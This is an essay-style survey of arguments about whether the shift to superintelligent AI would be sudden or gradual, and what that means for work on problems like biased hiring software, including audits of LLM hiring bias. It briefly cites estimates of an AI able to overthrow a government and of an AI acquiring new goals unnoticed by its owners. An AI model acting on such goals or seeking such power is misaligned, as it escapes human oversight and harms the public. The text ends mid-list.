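# Hard takeoff to artificial general intelligence and the time left to fix social problems

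## What a hard takeoff is and why it bears on social problems

A hard takeoff is a transition, within days to months, from AI that roughly matches people to AI that far exceeds them. Mathematicians, economists and computer scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether one can happen. The question matters for social policy because legislatures and courts take years to act, and a hard takeoff would be over before they could respond.

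Suppose a statistician who cares about unfair hiring has two job offers. The first is a ten-year effort against discriminatory software that screens job applications before a person reads them. She would test the software, supply evidence for lawsuits and help draft rules for employers. The second is to prepare governments for AI systems that can do AI research without people, which might arrive in two years. Suppose she takes the first job. If the AI systems arrive in two years and transform the economy within months, she will have finished a fifth of the hiring work, and the hiring system she was reforming may no longer exist. If she takes the second job and the systems don't arrive, applicants whom the screening software wrongly rejects will keep losing work for a decade while she prepares for something that never comes. Two years is a plausible estimate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues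 (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Some companies set the bar higher, and OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* reserves the term for systems "generally smarter than humans". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, roughly defines "far" as twice the gap between the median professional and the best person in a field, and a superintelligence must exceed the best person by that much in virtually every field.

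Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge contrasted soft and hard takeoffs. His soft takeoff takes years, and people might disagree afterwards about when it began and ended. His hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors, so it begins like an avalanche or an earthquake. "Hard takeoff" can also mean one that lasts days to months. This looser sense is more useful for policy, because few legislatures can respond to a new problem even in three months. It also better fits the AI Futures Project's simulations, in which the fastest takeoffs last months.

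The usual explanation of how a takeoff could be so short is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term for the whole range from people doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon fizzle out. By that definition, recursive self-improvement is already under way, but that doesn't tell us how fast it will go. An intelligence explosion is the strong form, which Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They describe a cycle in which better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which produces still better AI systems. This cycle can run quickly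 in software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas getting better chips from factories takes longer.

### Where the idea comes from

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Later writers quote the version by the statistician I. J. Good (1965), who argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, because designing machines is one of those activities. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the twentieth century ended.

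Vinge (1993) wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs along the way. In a 2008 debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world, while the economist Robin Hanson expected growth to spread across many firms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide public and argued that people would need to work out how to control a superintelligent system before one existed.

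Critics responded to Bostrom by citing surveys in which most experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) recount the reply that his argument never assumed it would arrive soon.

### When takeoff starts and how long it lasts

The research organisation METR distinguishes timelines from takeoff in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Timelines are the time until AI can do AI research, and takeoff is the time from then until superintelligence. Someone who expects superintelligence in twenty years may expect steady progress throughout, or nineteen ordinary years followed by one of very rapid change. These two forecasts call for quite different preparations, even though they have the same end date.

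Forecasters therefore give separate odds for when advanced AI will arrive and how quickly superintelligence will follow. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, Eli Lifland gave a 50% chance that coding would be fully automated by mid-2032. He gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within one year of that automation and a 60% chance within three. He and his colleagues have since moved their dates years earlier, but an earlier date does not by itself make the takeoff shorter.

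The two quantities combine in four ways. The table applies each combination to the statistician's choice. Here "soon" means two years, "late" means twenty, "sudden" means a few months and "gradual" means about ten years.

| | Sudden takeoff | Gradual takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Automated research comes soon** | Events overtake the hiring effort in its second year. Only work that pays off within two years, or that shapes the transition itself, helps anyone. | The hiring effort finishes partway through the takeoff, on software that has changed several times. Courts and legislatures can still respond to each stage. |
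| **Automated research comes late** | The hiring effort finishes, and applicants benefit for about ten years. Preparation for the transition has to come beforehand, with little warning of the date. | There is time for both jobs, one after the other, and for correcting mistakes. Dropping the hiring work gains little and costs applicants many years of unfair rejections. |

A sudden takeoff leaves society with less time to adapt and less experience to draw on. Ord points out that when capabilities jump further with each new model, society loses the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. Chan and colleagues add that many protective measures depend on slow activity in the physical world. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. They conclude that governments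 must prepare plans in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. According to OpenAI, a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place.

The start date of AGI and the length of takeoff may not be independent. OpenAI wrote that many of its staff considered an early start with a slow takeoff the safest of the four combinations. This makes sense only if waiting makes a sudden takeoff more likely, since a late start with an equally slow takeoff would otherwise offer the same benefits and more years to prepare. OpenAI thought waiting would have this effect because of "compute overhang". If chips keep improving while AI research stands still, the first AGI will have a great deal of spare hardware to run on and could advance very fast. OpenAI also thought that developers could coordinate more easily if AGI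 came early. Participants in the forum thread *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, which quotes the passage, doubted both points. One replied that the release of ChatGPT had intensified the race between companies, which makes coordination harder. Another asked why someone worried about spare hardware would be raising money to manufacture more chips, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then was. These replies weaken OpenAI's case for hurrying, but they do not show that the start date and the length of takeoff are unrelated.

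### Which social problems, and what work on them looks like

Four problems recur in this debate: discrimination by automated decisions, job loss, surveillance, and the concentration of power in a few companies or governments. Researchers often call such problems "near-term", meaning that society already faces them, and reserve "long-term" for the effects of much more advanced AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone object that these labels conflate how advanced a system is with how long its effects last. For example, a crude screening program in use today could deepen an inequality that persists for generations after the program is gone.

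A hard takeoff would also affect the four problems differently. Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to bring labour disruption forward and erode the checks on power. They argue that checks within and between states and companies work only while no actor can vastly out-think the others, and that a government that automates its key functions needs the cooperation of fewer people. Both problems could therefore become much worse within months. The most extreme danger is lock-in, where a value, an institution or a distribution of power becomes so firmly fixed that later generations cannot readily change it. Discrimination, by contrast, harms people now, whether or not a takeoff ever comes.

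Near-term fairness work is the research, audits, lawsuits and rules that reduce discrimination and unequal harm from AI already in use. One example of the research is an audit of hiring decisions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen large language models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, with a method that economists developed for human employers. The researchers took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and wrote four pairs of fictitious applicants for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

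The result depends only on pairs in which the two applicants get different answers. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, there were 1,396 such pairs. Only the White-named applicant got a "yes" in 953 of them, and only the Black-named applicant did in 443. The difference of 510 is a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs in favour of White names. A large field experiment with human recruiters at 108 big American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points.

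None of the thirteen later models showed a significant gap in that direction. Nine significantly favoured Black names, including Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.70 points, GLM-5.1 by 1.60 and the small Llama 3.1 by 3.01. Four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no significant gap. Ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women. Gao and colleagues regard a gap in either direction as a failure of equal treatment. Their evidence for a reversal between generations is weak because it relies on a single model from 2023. They also tested models outside any screening product and had them answer in one word, so an employer's product may behave differently.

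A different question can produce the opposite answer. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five mostly older models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with identical work records and asked, among other things, for a salary estimate. The male versions got a higher average estimate in every combination of model and recruiter role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Part of that gap came from adjectives such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. When the researchers used the same adjectives for both, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) gives the general warning in its subtitle, "Instrument Effects Rival Demographic Bias in LLM Decision Audits". A developer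 who has closed the gap in interview invitations may still have one in salary estimates, and would need a second test to find out.

This is much of the reason the statistician's first job could take ten years. The models can change quickly. In the fourteen months between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, the racial gap in OpenAI's models went from 2.12 points in favour of White names to 0.61 points in favour of Black names. Holding anyone responsible takes longer. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and the European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants, but did not decide whether the tools had done so.

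## The case that the transition will be sudden

A class action such as the one against Workday can take years to reach a verdict, much longer than a hard takeoff would last. The argument for expecting one starts with Good's 1965 paper, which left a gap that later writers have tried to fill.

### Good's argument and its missing step

Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than people at every intellectual activity, would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. His reasoning has five steps:

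1. People build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine is better at it than people are.
3. The machine can therefore improve on the best that people can design, which includes itself.
4. Its successor can do the same, and each improvement makes the next one easier or quicker.
5. Machine intelligence therefore climbs rapidly and leaves human intelligence far behind.

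Good gave no reason to believe the second half of step 4. Even if a machine could design a better machine, each further improvement might be harder than the last.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered the most crucial assumption in the argument for an intelligence explosion to be the "proportionality thesis", which holds that when a system becomes more intelligent, it becomes proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. The thesis could fail because intelligence has a ceiling, because more intelligent systems are not always better designers, or because returns diminish. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10% gain in one generation leads to a 5% gain in the next and 2.5% in the one after. If the gains keep halving, the machines never become more than about 21% more intelligent than they were at the start.

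Even if the thesis holds, the climb could be slow. Chalmers was willing to defend "within decades" for the step from slightly superhuman AI to superintelligence, though he thought "within years" was also reasonable. A sudden takeoff requires each generation to arrive sooner than the last. Chalmers recounts a 1996 argument in which Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles after every two years of researchers' work, and that the researchers are programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third takes six months. The first three doublings take three and a half years, and all the rest would fit into the following six months. Physical limits would stop the series well before that, and Yudkowsky no longer endorses the date he derived from it. But the example shows how a process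 could look ordinary for years and then finish within months.

Chalmers also showed that the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. The argument works if AI has one skill, such as programming, that it can use to improve that same skill, and if its other abilities improve along with it.

### Reinvesting the gains

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to say what would make step 4 true. He asked how much ability an AI gains when it uses its current ability to improve itself, and called this gain the return on cognitive reinvestment.

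He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. In Fermi's reactor, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that were released late. If the immediately released neutrons alone had been enough to sustain the same rate of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on how much each round produces and how long the round takes.

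Yudkowsky applied this to AI. If the return is below one, each gain leads to a smaller gain and progress fizzles out. If it is slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up growth across the whole economy, a view he attributed to Hanson. If it is far above one and the rounds are short, the result is a hard takeoff. He expected an AI to choose short rounds, rewriting its own software or renting more computers long before it built a chip factory. An investor who earns 0.1% every hour and reinvests it ends the year with about 6,300 times the stake, far more than from an investment that returns 100 times the stake after a year.

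Yudkowsky's evidence that the returns are large came mostly from human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. The brain also uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had brought our ancestors little benefit, brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient. But human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concluded that if a blind process could make steady gains, a designer that gets smarter with each gain should make them faster and faster.

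The fossil record is evidence against the idea that every small gain in intelligence requires an enormous increase in effort or brain size. It is much weaker evidence about AI companies because, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, the problems that are hard for evolution differ from those that are hard for engineers. He also expected a self-improving AI either to stall or to improve explosively, with little in between. The past year does not fit that prediction well. AI systems now do a large part of the work on their successors, and progress has sped up, but not explosively. However, people still direct that work, and Yudkowsky was describing an AI that improves without outside help.

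Bostrom put the same question as a ratio in *Superintelligence*:

**rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance**

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The rate of progress is the first divided by the second, so if effort doubles while recalcitrance rises by half, progress becomes a third faster. Bostrom expected effort to rise as a promising project attracted money and staff, and then to rise much further once the system started to do the work itself. He also thought recalcitrance might be low around human level, partly because a new AI could quickly use spare hardware and everything people had already written.

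The equation is hard to test because Bostrom gave no way to measure intelligence. Learning from existing text is a one-time benefit, and developers have already used much of that text. The case for a sudden takeoff therefore now depends mainly on effort and how much AI could increase it.

### A research workforce made of software

The cycle that Chan and colleagues describe runs on all of a company's AI systems, which act as a growing research workforce, whereas Good imagined a single machine. More efficient code lets the company run more copies of a model on the same chips, and better training methods and data make each copy a better researcher. Neither improvement requires new chips, so the next round can start almost at once.

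Earlier technologies also helped to improve themselves without causing runaway progress. Engineers use computers to design faster computers, for example. Chan and colleagues think AI may be different because of how much of the work it will do. Suppose a project's tasks must be done one after another, and AI becomes ten times faster at its share. If AI does half the work, the project still takes 55% of the original time. If AI does 99% of it, the project takes about 11%. The same improvement in AI therefore matters much more when people do almost none of the work.

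To see how large the workforce could be, Chan and colleagues count tokens, the words and fragments of words that language models produce. They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In a set of AI research tasks that human experts also attempted, models produced an average of about 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. This gives:

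**10¹³ tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers**

That is 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands employed by the leading AI companies. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million.

The calculation assumes that expert-level AI researchers would cost about as much to run as today's models, and that OpenAI would use all its capacity for running models on them. A company that kept serving customers could run fewer of them. If they cost a hundred times more to run, the central estimate would fall to 200,000, still far more than any company's research staff. A shortage of researchers therefore looks unlikely to hold back a company that reaches expert-level AI.

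It is much less clear how much faster research would go with 20 million researchers. Many would duplicate one another's work, and they would all need chips for their experiments. Yudkowsky, however, argued that better minds matter more than faster or larger ones, and that all of these matter more than additional minds, since no number of chimpanzees can do a human scientist's work. If he is right, a headcount underestimates the speedup because it leaves out the most important gains.

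Chan and colleagues expect the automated workforce to grow a hundredfold within months or years of full automation, even if efficiency keeps improving only at its current pace. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

Several things could slow the cycle. Discoveries may get harder to find, and forecasts of whether a growing workforce can make up for this rely on estimates from past research. Experiments may need more chips than the company has, and some tasks may be hard to automate. Data could also run short, because the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even today's rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers already get around this by training models on their own successful attempts, but in biology, checking an attempt may require waiting for a laboratory result.

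Training time is a particular obstacle to a hard takeoff. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so a six-month takeoff would have room for only about two full training runs. To go faster, companies would have to keep improving an existing model with shorter rounds of additional training, or train new models much more quickly. Chan and colleagues consider both plausible but have no direct evidence of how far either could go.

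### Software, chip designs and chip factories

AI could improve AI through chips as well as software. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish feedback loops in software, chip design and chip production. They expect companies to automate software research first, because it is entirely digital and AI developers have data on their own work. Chip design would come later, because much of the knowledge belongs to specialists at other companies and experiments need physical equipment. Chip production would come last, because it also needs capable robots.

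The table gives the odds that, after full automation, each jump in capability takes less time than the one before. The odds are cumulative because each loop would probably still be running when the next one starts.

| Feedback loop | What AI does | Main delay | Odds of acceleration with this loop and those above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves training methods, data and code | About three months to train a new model, and much less to refine an existing one | About 50% |
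| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways of making them | Many months to bring the technology into factories and make a new stock of chips | About 75% |
| Chip production | Uses robots to build and run more chip factories | Years to build a factory | About 90% |

These odds leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. Davidson and colleagues are most confident about chip production because robots that can build robots would double their own numbers, and any improvement in their design would add to that growth. But factories take years to build, so a takeoff within months would have to come mostly from software, where the chance of acceleration is only about even. Someone could reasonably expect AI to cause explosive progress eventually and still doubt a hard takeoff.

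Progress could also jump without continuing to accelerate. The pace might increase many-fold when AI first takes over from human researchers, then slow as discoveries become harder. Whether this would be enough to make the transition sudden depends partly on how much improvement is left to find. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software research could improve AI by as much as a 10¹³-fold increase in computing power would. If capabilities keep rising with computing power as they have recently, that would amount to about four more advances the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

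The type of explosion would also affect who gains power from it. Davidson and colleagues think a software explosion, the fastest type, would probably begin in the United States and concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. An explosion that needed new chips and factories would give more countries and a much wider range of industries some influence over it.

### Mathematics as a preview

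Some of the most recent arguments rely on what AI has already done in other fields. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says that earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even a couple of months, and that superintelligence would follow by 2030.

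Progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in 2025 they reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By autumn 2026 an AI had solved, in 88 hours, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Computers can check answers in mathematics, so a model can make a huge number of attempts and learn which ones succeed. Patel thinks AI research is similar, because a company can test whether a change makes a model better.

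Toby Ord objected that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or open up new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without these abilities. He adds that AI companies need them less than mathematicians do, because mathematicians prove theorems largely to understand the subject better, while an AI company mostly wants to know which methods work. Much of the progress may come from persistence and combining existing ideas. For example, many researchers had identified attention, a method for relating distant parts of a text, before the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. One AI researcher told Patel that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

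Patel's conclusion, like that of Chalmers's version of Good's argument, holds only if a narrow skill at research produces general improvements. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) concedes that current AI is worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit his videos. But it is far better than GPT-3 at practically every task, even though many of the advances between them began in narrow fields. Researchers developed the transformer for translation and early reasoning models for school mathematics and simple coding, and both proved useful much more widely. Patel expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as was made in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

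Cindy Wu objected on X that researchers first have to decide what to measure. On her account, most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into targets that a model can't cheat on. Patel suggests measures such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cites a study he funded of datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the improvement in models' initial training than better designs did. The data improved mostly through better filtering or generating more of it, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

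This argument is a good answer to the worry that every advance will need new data from human specialists, but it is less convincing about measurement. A model could become much better at predicting text or learning video games and still be unable to run a year-long research project. If automated researchers improve whatever is easy to score, the scores may rise very fast while everything else improves much more slowly.

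### The stages in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turns the argument into a story with specific dates about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In mid-2025, AI assistants struggle with everyday errands, while less visible systems begin to change how programmers and researchers work. In late 2025, OpenBrain is building the world's largest data centres to train a model using 200 times the computing power used to train GPT-4.

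The team now divides the later stages by what AI can take over. After AI automates coding, the next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Next comes "top-expert-dominating AI", which could do all white-collar work, and then superintelligence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the gap between the superhuman AI researcher and top-expert-dominating AI should be short because a company can use the first to build the second.

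For the statistician who studies hiring software, the order of the milestones matters as much as their dates. A superhuman AI researcher might work entirely inside one company while employers elsewhere keep using the same screening tools. Most of the economic disruption could then arrive at the next milestone, leaving courts and legislatures little time between the two to notice.

The sequence assumes that skill at AI research carries over to other work, that chips and training time do not delay it for long, and that nobody stops it. Kokotajlo and colleagues did not treat the last assumption as certain, so they wrote one ending in which companies race and another in which they slow down. They tested the story in about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, although their median estimates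 were later.

Kokotajlo also has a good forecasting record. In a scenario he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted models that reason step by step, American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. Those forecasts were about what people and companies would do while people still did the research, so they provide little evidence of how quickly an automated researcher would produce a superintelligence.

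## The case that the transition will be gradual

Critics of scenarios like *AI 2027* argue that progress comes in many small steps, that AI research will run into limits, and that society changes slowly whatever happens in the laboratory. People often conflate these claims, but someone can accept any one of them and reject the rest. How much time the statistician has depends on which claim is true. Small steps can follow one another within months, whereas if society needs decades to absorb a technology, there would be time for several ten-year projects.

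### Many small gains across many firms

Hanson has argued since his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky that AI will advance in small steps. He disputes the idea of what he calls a "local" explosion. In this scenario, a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources finds a powerful new design for AI and keeps it secret. Within days to months, the team's AI is better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world put together. Hanson describes the scenario, which he thinks resembles the plot of a supervillain comic, in a passage from his book *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*.

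Robin Hanson gives fifteen reasons to doubt a hard takeoff. Many rest on the idea that minds, like cities and economies, work well mainly because they get many details right, and that their overall design matters much less. In sixty years of AI research, a system's overall design had made only a modest difference to its performance, and better algorithms seemed to follow better hardware. Most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, and most economic progress does not come from basic research. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he adds that most of the value of tools comes from specialised ones, and he expects the same of intelligence. A team that wanted to pull far ahead would therefore need many separate improvements, while its competitors were making their own.

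By 2023 Hanson had reduced the argument to three properties that an explosive technology would need. It would have to arrive in a large jump, improve a broad range of abilities and stay secret inside one project for a long time, according to a passage quoted in *What are reasonable AI fears?*. Each property is rare, and the combination is rarer. He put the chance of the full scenario, in which the AI also acquires new goals without its owners noticing, at much less than 1%.

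Part of Hanson's argument has held up well. Patel's study of model training found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, which is roughly what Hanson would have predicted. But his 2014 view that software might take centuries to rival human abilities has held up badly. His argument is also mostly about whether one project can outrun the others. If five large companies automated their research in the same year and copied each other's improvements, none of them would take over the world, but courts and legislatures would have no more time to respond than if a single company had done it alone.

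### What "slow" means

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the gradual view a testable definition. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. In his view, that system would already transform the world, and growth would be almost as fast as with the better one.

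The research group AI Impacts checked the rule against history by looking for periods in which world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found only two candidates, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a likely one between 10,000 and 4000 BC. This gives Christiano some support, though estimates of output that far back are very rough, and nothing in the record resembles automated research.

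The word "slow" is misleading here. Output that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year. At 3% a year, close to the recent rate, doubling takes about 23 years. If output doubled in four years, then in two, then in one, it would meet Christiano's condition, yet the economy would be eight times larger after seven years. If a ten-year effort against unfair hiring software began at the same time, it would still have three years left. Bostrom reserved "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, and would have called this one moderate.

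Smooth technical progress can also produce a sudden change in the economy. The forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* makes this point by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at 1% of output and quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3% a year. Total output then grows by 6% in the first year, 14% in the second, 42% in the third and 113% in the fourth. The AI part grows at a constant rate with no breakthrough, yet total output more than doubles in a single year, after growing by less than 80% over the previous four. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition.

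Ord makes the related point that AI capabilities could grow faster than any exponential without heading for infinity at a fixed date, so ruling out a literal singularity does not rule out an explosion. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano himself now sees a one-in-three chance of an AI able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, and that he wants a pause. Continuous progress may give people more warning, but it does not guarantee them years to act on it.

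### Naam's case for limits

A stronger reason to expect a gradual transition would be that AI research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who is usually optimistic about technology, defends this view in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects progress to be very fast compared with almost any other technology. But he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

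That puts the strength of today's loop at 0.1 to 0.2, where a loop of strength 1 barely keeps going. In Yudkowsky's chain reaction analogy, a 10% improvement in AI would lead to a further improvement of only 1% or 2%, and the one after that would be negligible. People and new chips would have to supply nearly all the progress from outside the loop.

Naam cites figures from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose to 124 times its earlier level but the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. A 124-fold increase is almost seven doublings, so each doubling of AI use went with about 7% more experiments. OpenAI's models also needed human help on research tasks much shorter than those their coding-test scores had suggested they could handle alone. Naam adds that returns diminish steeply for both training and "thinking time", the computing a model does before it answers. He also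 notes Anthropic's report that more powerful AI has been key to *maintaining* the current pace, which suggests that some of AI's contribution only keeps progress from slowing.

The experiment count is weaker evidence than it looks. Experiments use chips, so a company with a fixed supply of them cannot run 124 times as many experiments just by adding agents. The count also does not show whether the agents chose better experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with the company's measures of activity, but concluded that agents were speeding up research meaningfully. That is compatible with a weak loop, though not obviously with one as weak as 0.1.

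The estimate of the loop's strength comes from an economic model that Naam himself calls tentatively calibrated. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the model's co-authors call their choice of numbers very loose and a first draft. They are least sure how much a more capable AI speeds up algorithmic progress, and the sceptic's case depends on that effect being small. They considered shortages of data, chips and experiments, found none of the evidence overwhelming, and concluded they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

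Later evidence weakens Naam's argument that progress showed no sign of speeding up. In November, after three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Naam's point about cost is better supported. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last.

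About three weeks after his first article, Naam (2026) granted in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that more agents can solve many problems faster. But in the experiments he examined, adding agents did much less to help them solve *harder* problems, and the gains shrank quickly and sometimes stopped. If the same is true of AI research, the 20 million researchers in Chan and colleagues' calculation would be far less useful than you would expect from their number. Naam admits that he has fewer experiments to go on than he would like. But Smith's introduction on the same page notes that many people credit a large swarm of agents with solving the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the hardest in mathematics, so swarms do sometimes help with very hard problems, at least where a computer can check the answer.

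### Patel's replies

In November, Patel went through readers' objections. One reader, who uses AI at work every day, saw nothing like an approaching superintelligence and so doubted that Patel used AI daily himself. Patel agreed with much of this objection. For a year and a half he had argued that models are less productive than they could be because they lack basic learning abilities that people have. He also pointed out that information technology is about 1% of the economy, and that well-defined coding tasks are a small part of that.

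His answer was that AI research, unlike most jobs, offers many ways to check results. Another test he suggested was to train a model only on texts written before 1700 and see how quickly it works out general relativity. An AI that was poor at office work could still design a successor that was good at it.

This reply works against anyone who infers from a disappointing office assistant that a takeoff must be far away. It is less effective against Naam, whose evidence comes from AI research itself. Patel's best answer to Naam, in a passage that Smith quotes, is that AI already works about ten times as fast as people and that automated researchers would not need to stop at night. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. If they are the slow part, giving each of them 124 times as much AI would achieve little, but replacing them might achieve a great deal.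 In that case, little could be inferred from Naam's figures about a company that no longer waited for people.

The essay *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that when AI does 95% of a process, the remaining 5% can limit the speed of the whole, whether it consists of taste, creativity or bureaucracy. This is true, but if AI did its 95% instantly, the process would still run 20 times faster, and the six years of progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 would take less than four months. The remaining 5% would therefore prevent endless acceleration but not a hard takeoff. Chips and training time would slow progress much more than the remaining human tasks.

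Naam replies that full automation does not eliminate diminishing returns. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* weighs those returns against the much larger workforce automation would bring. Limited computing power might also prevent an intelligence explosion, but Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got divergent results from two versions of their model.

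Naam's data therefore justify doubt that an explosion has already begun, but they support much less confidence about what would follow full automation. Informed sceptics seem to hold their view with similar caution. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, who does not expect full automation until about 2040, still gives a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Even a 20% chance of losing most of her project's value is large enough to matter to the statistician.

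### Why society might change slowly anyway

Someone could accept everything Patel says about research and still expect a gradual transition outside the laboratory. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes three beliefs: that AI will soon improve itself, that superintelligence will soon follow, and that superintelligence will transform the world shortly after it arrives. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus on the third in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so.

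They divide the path from laboratory to society into stages:

- **Invention** produces a new method, such as the large language model.
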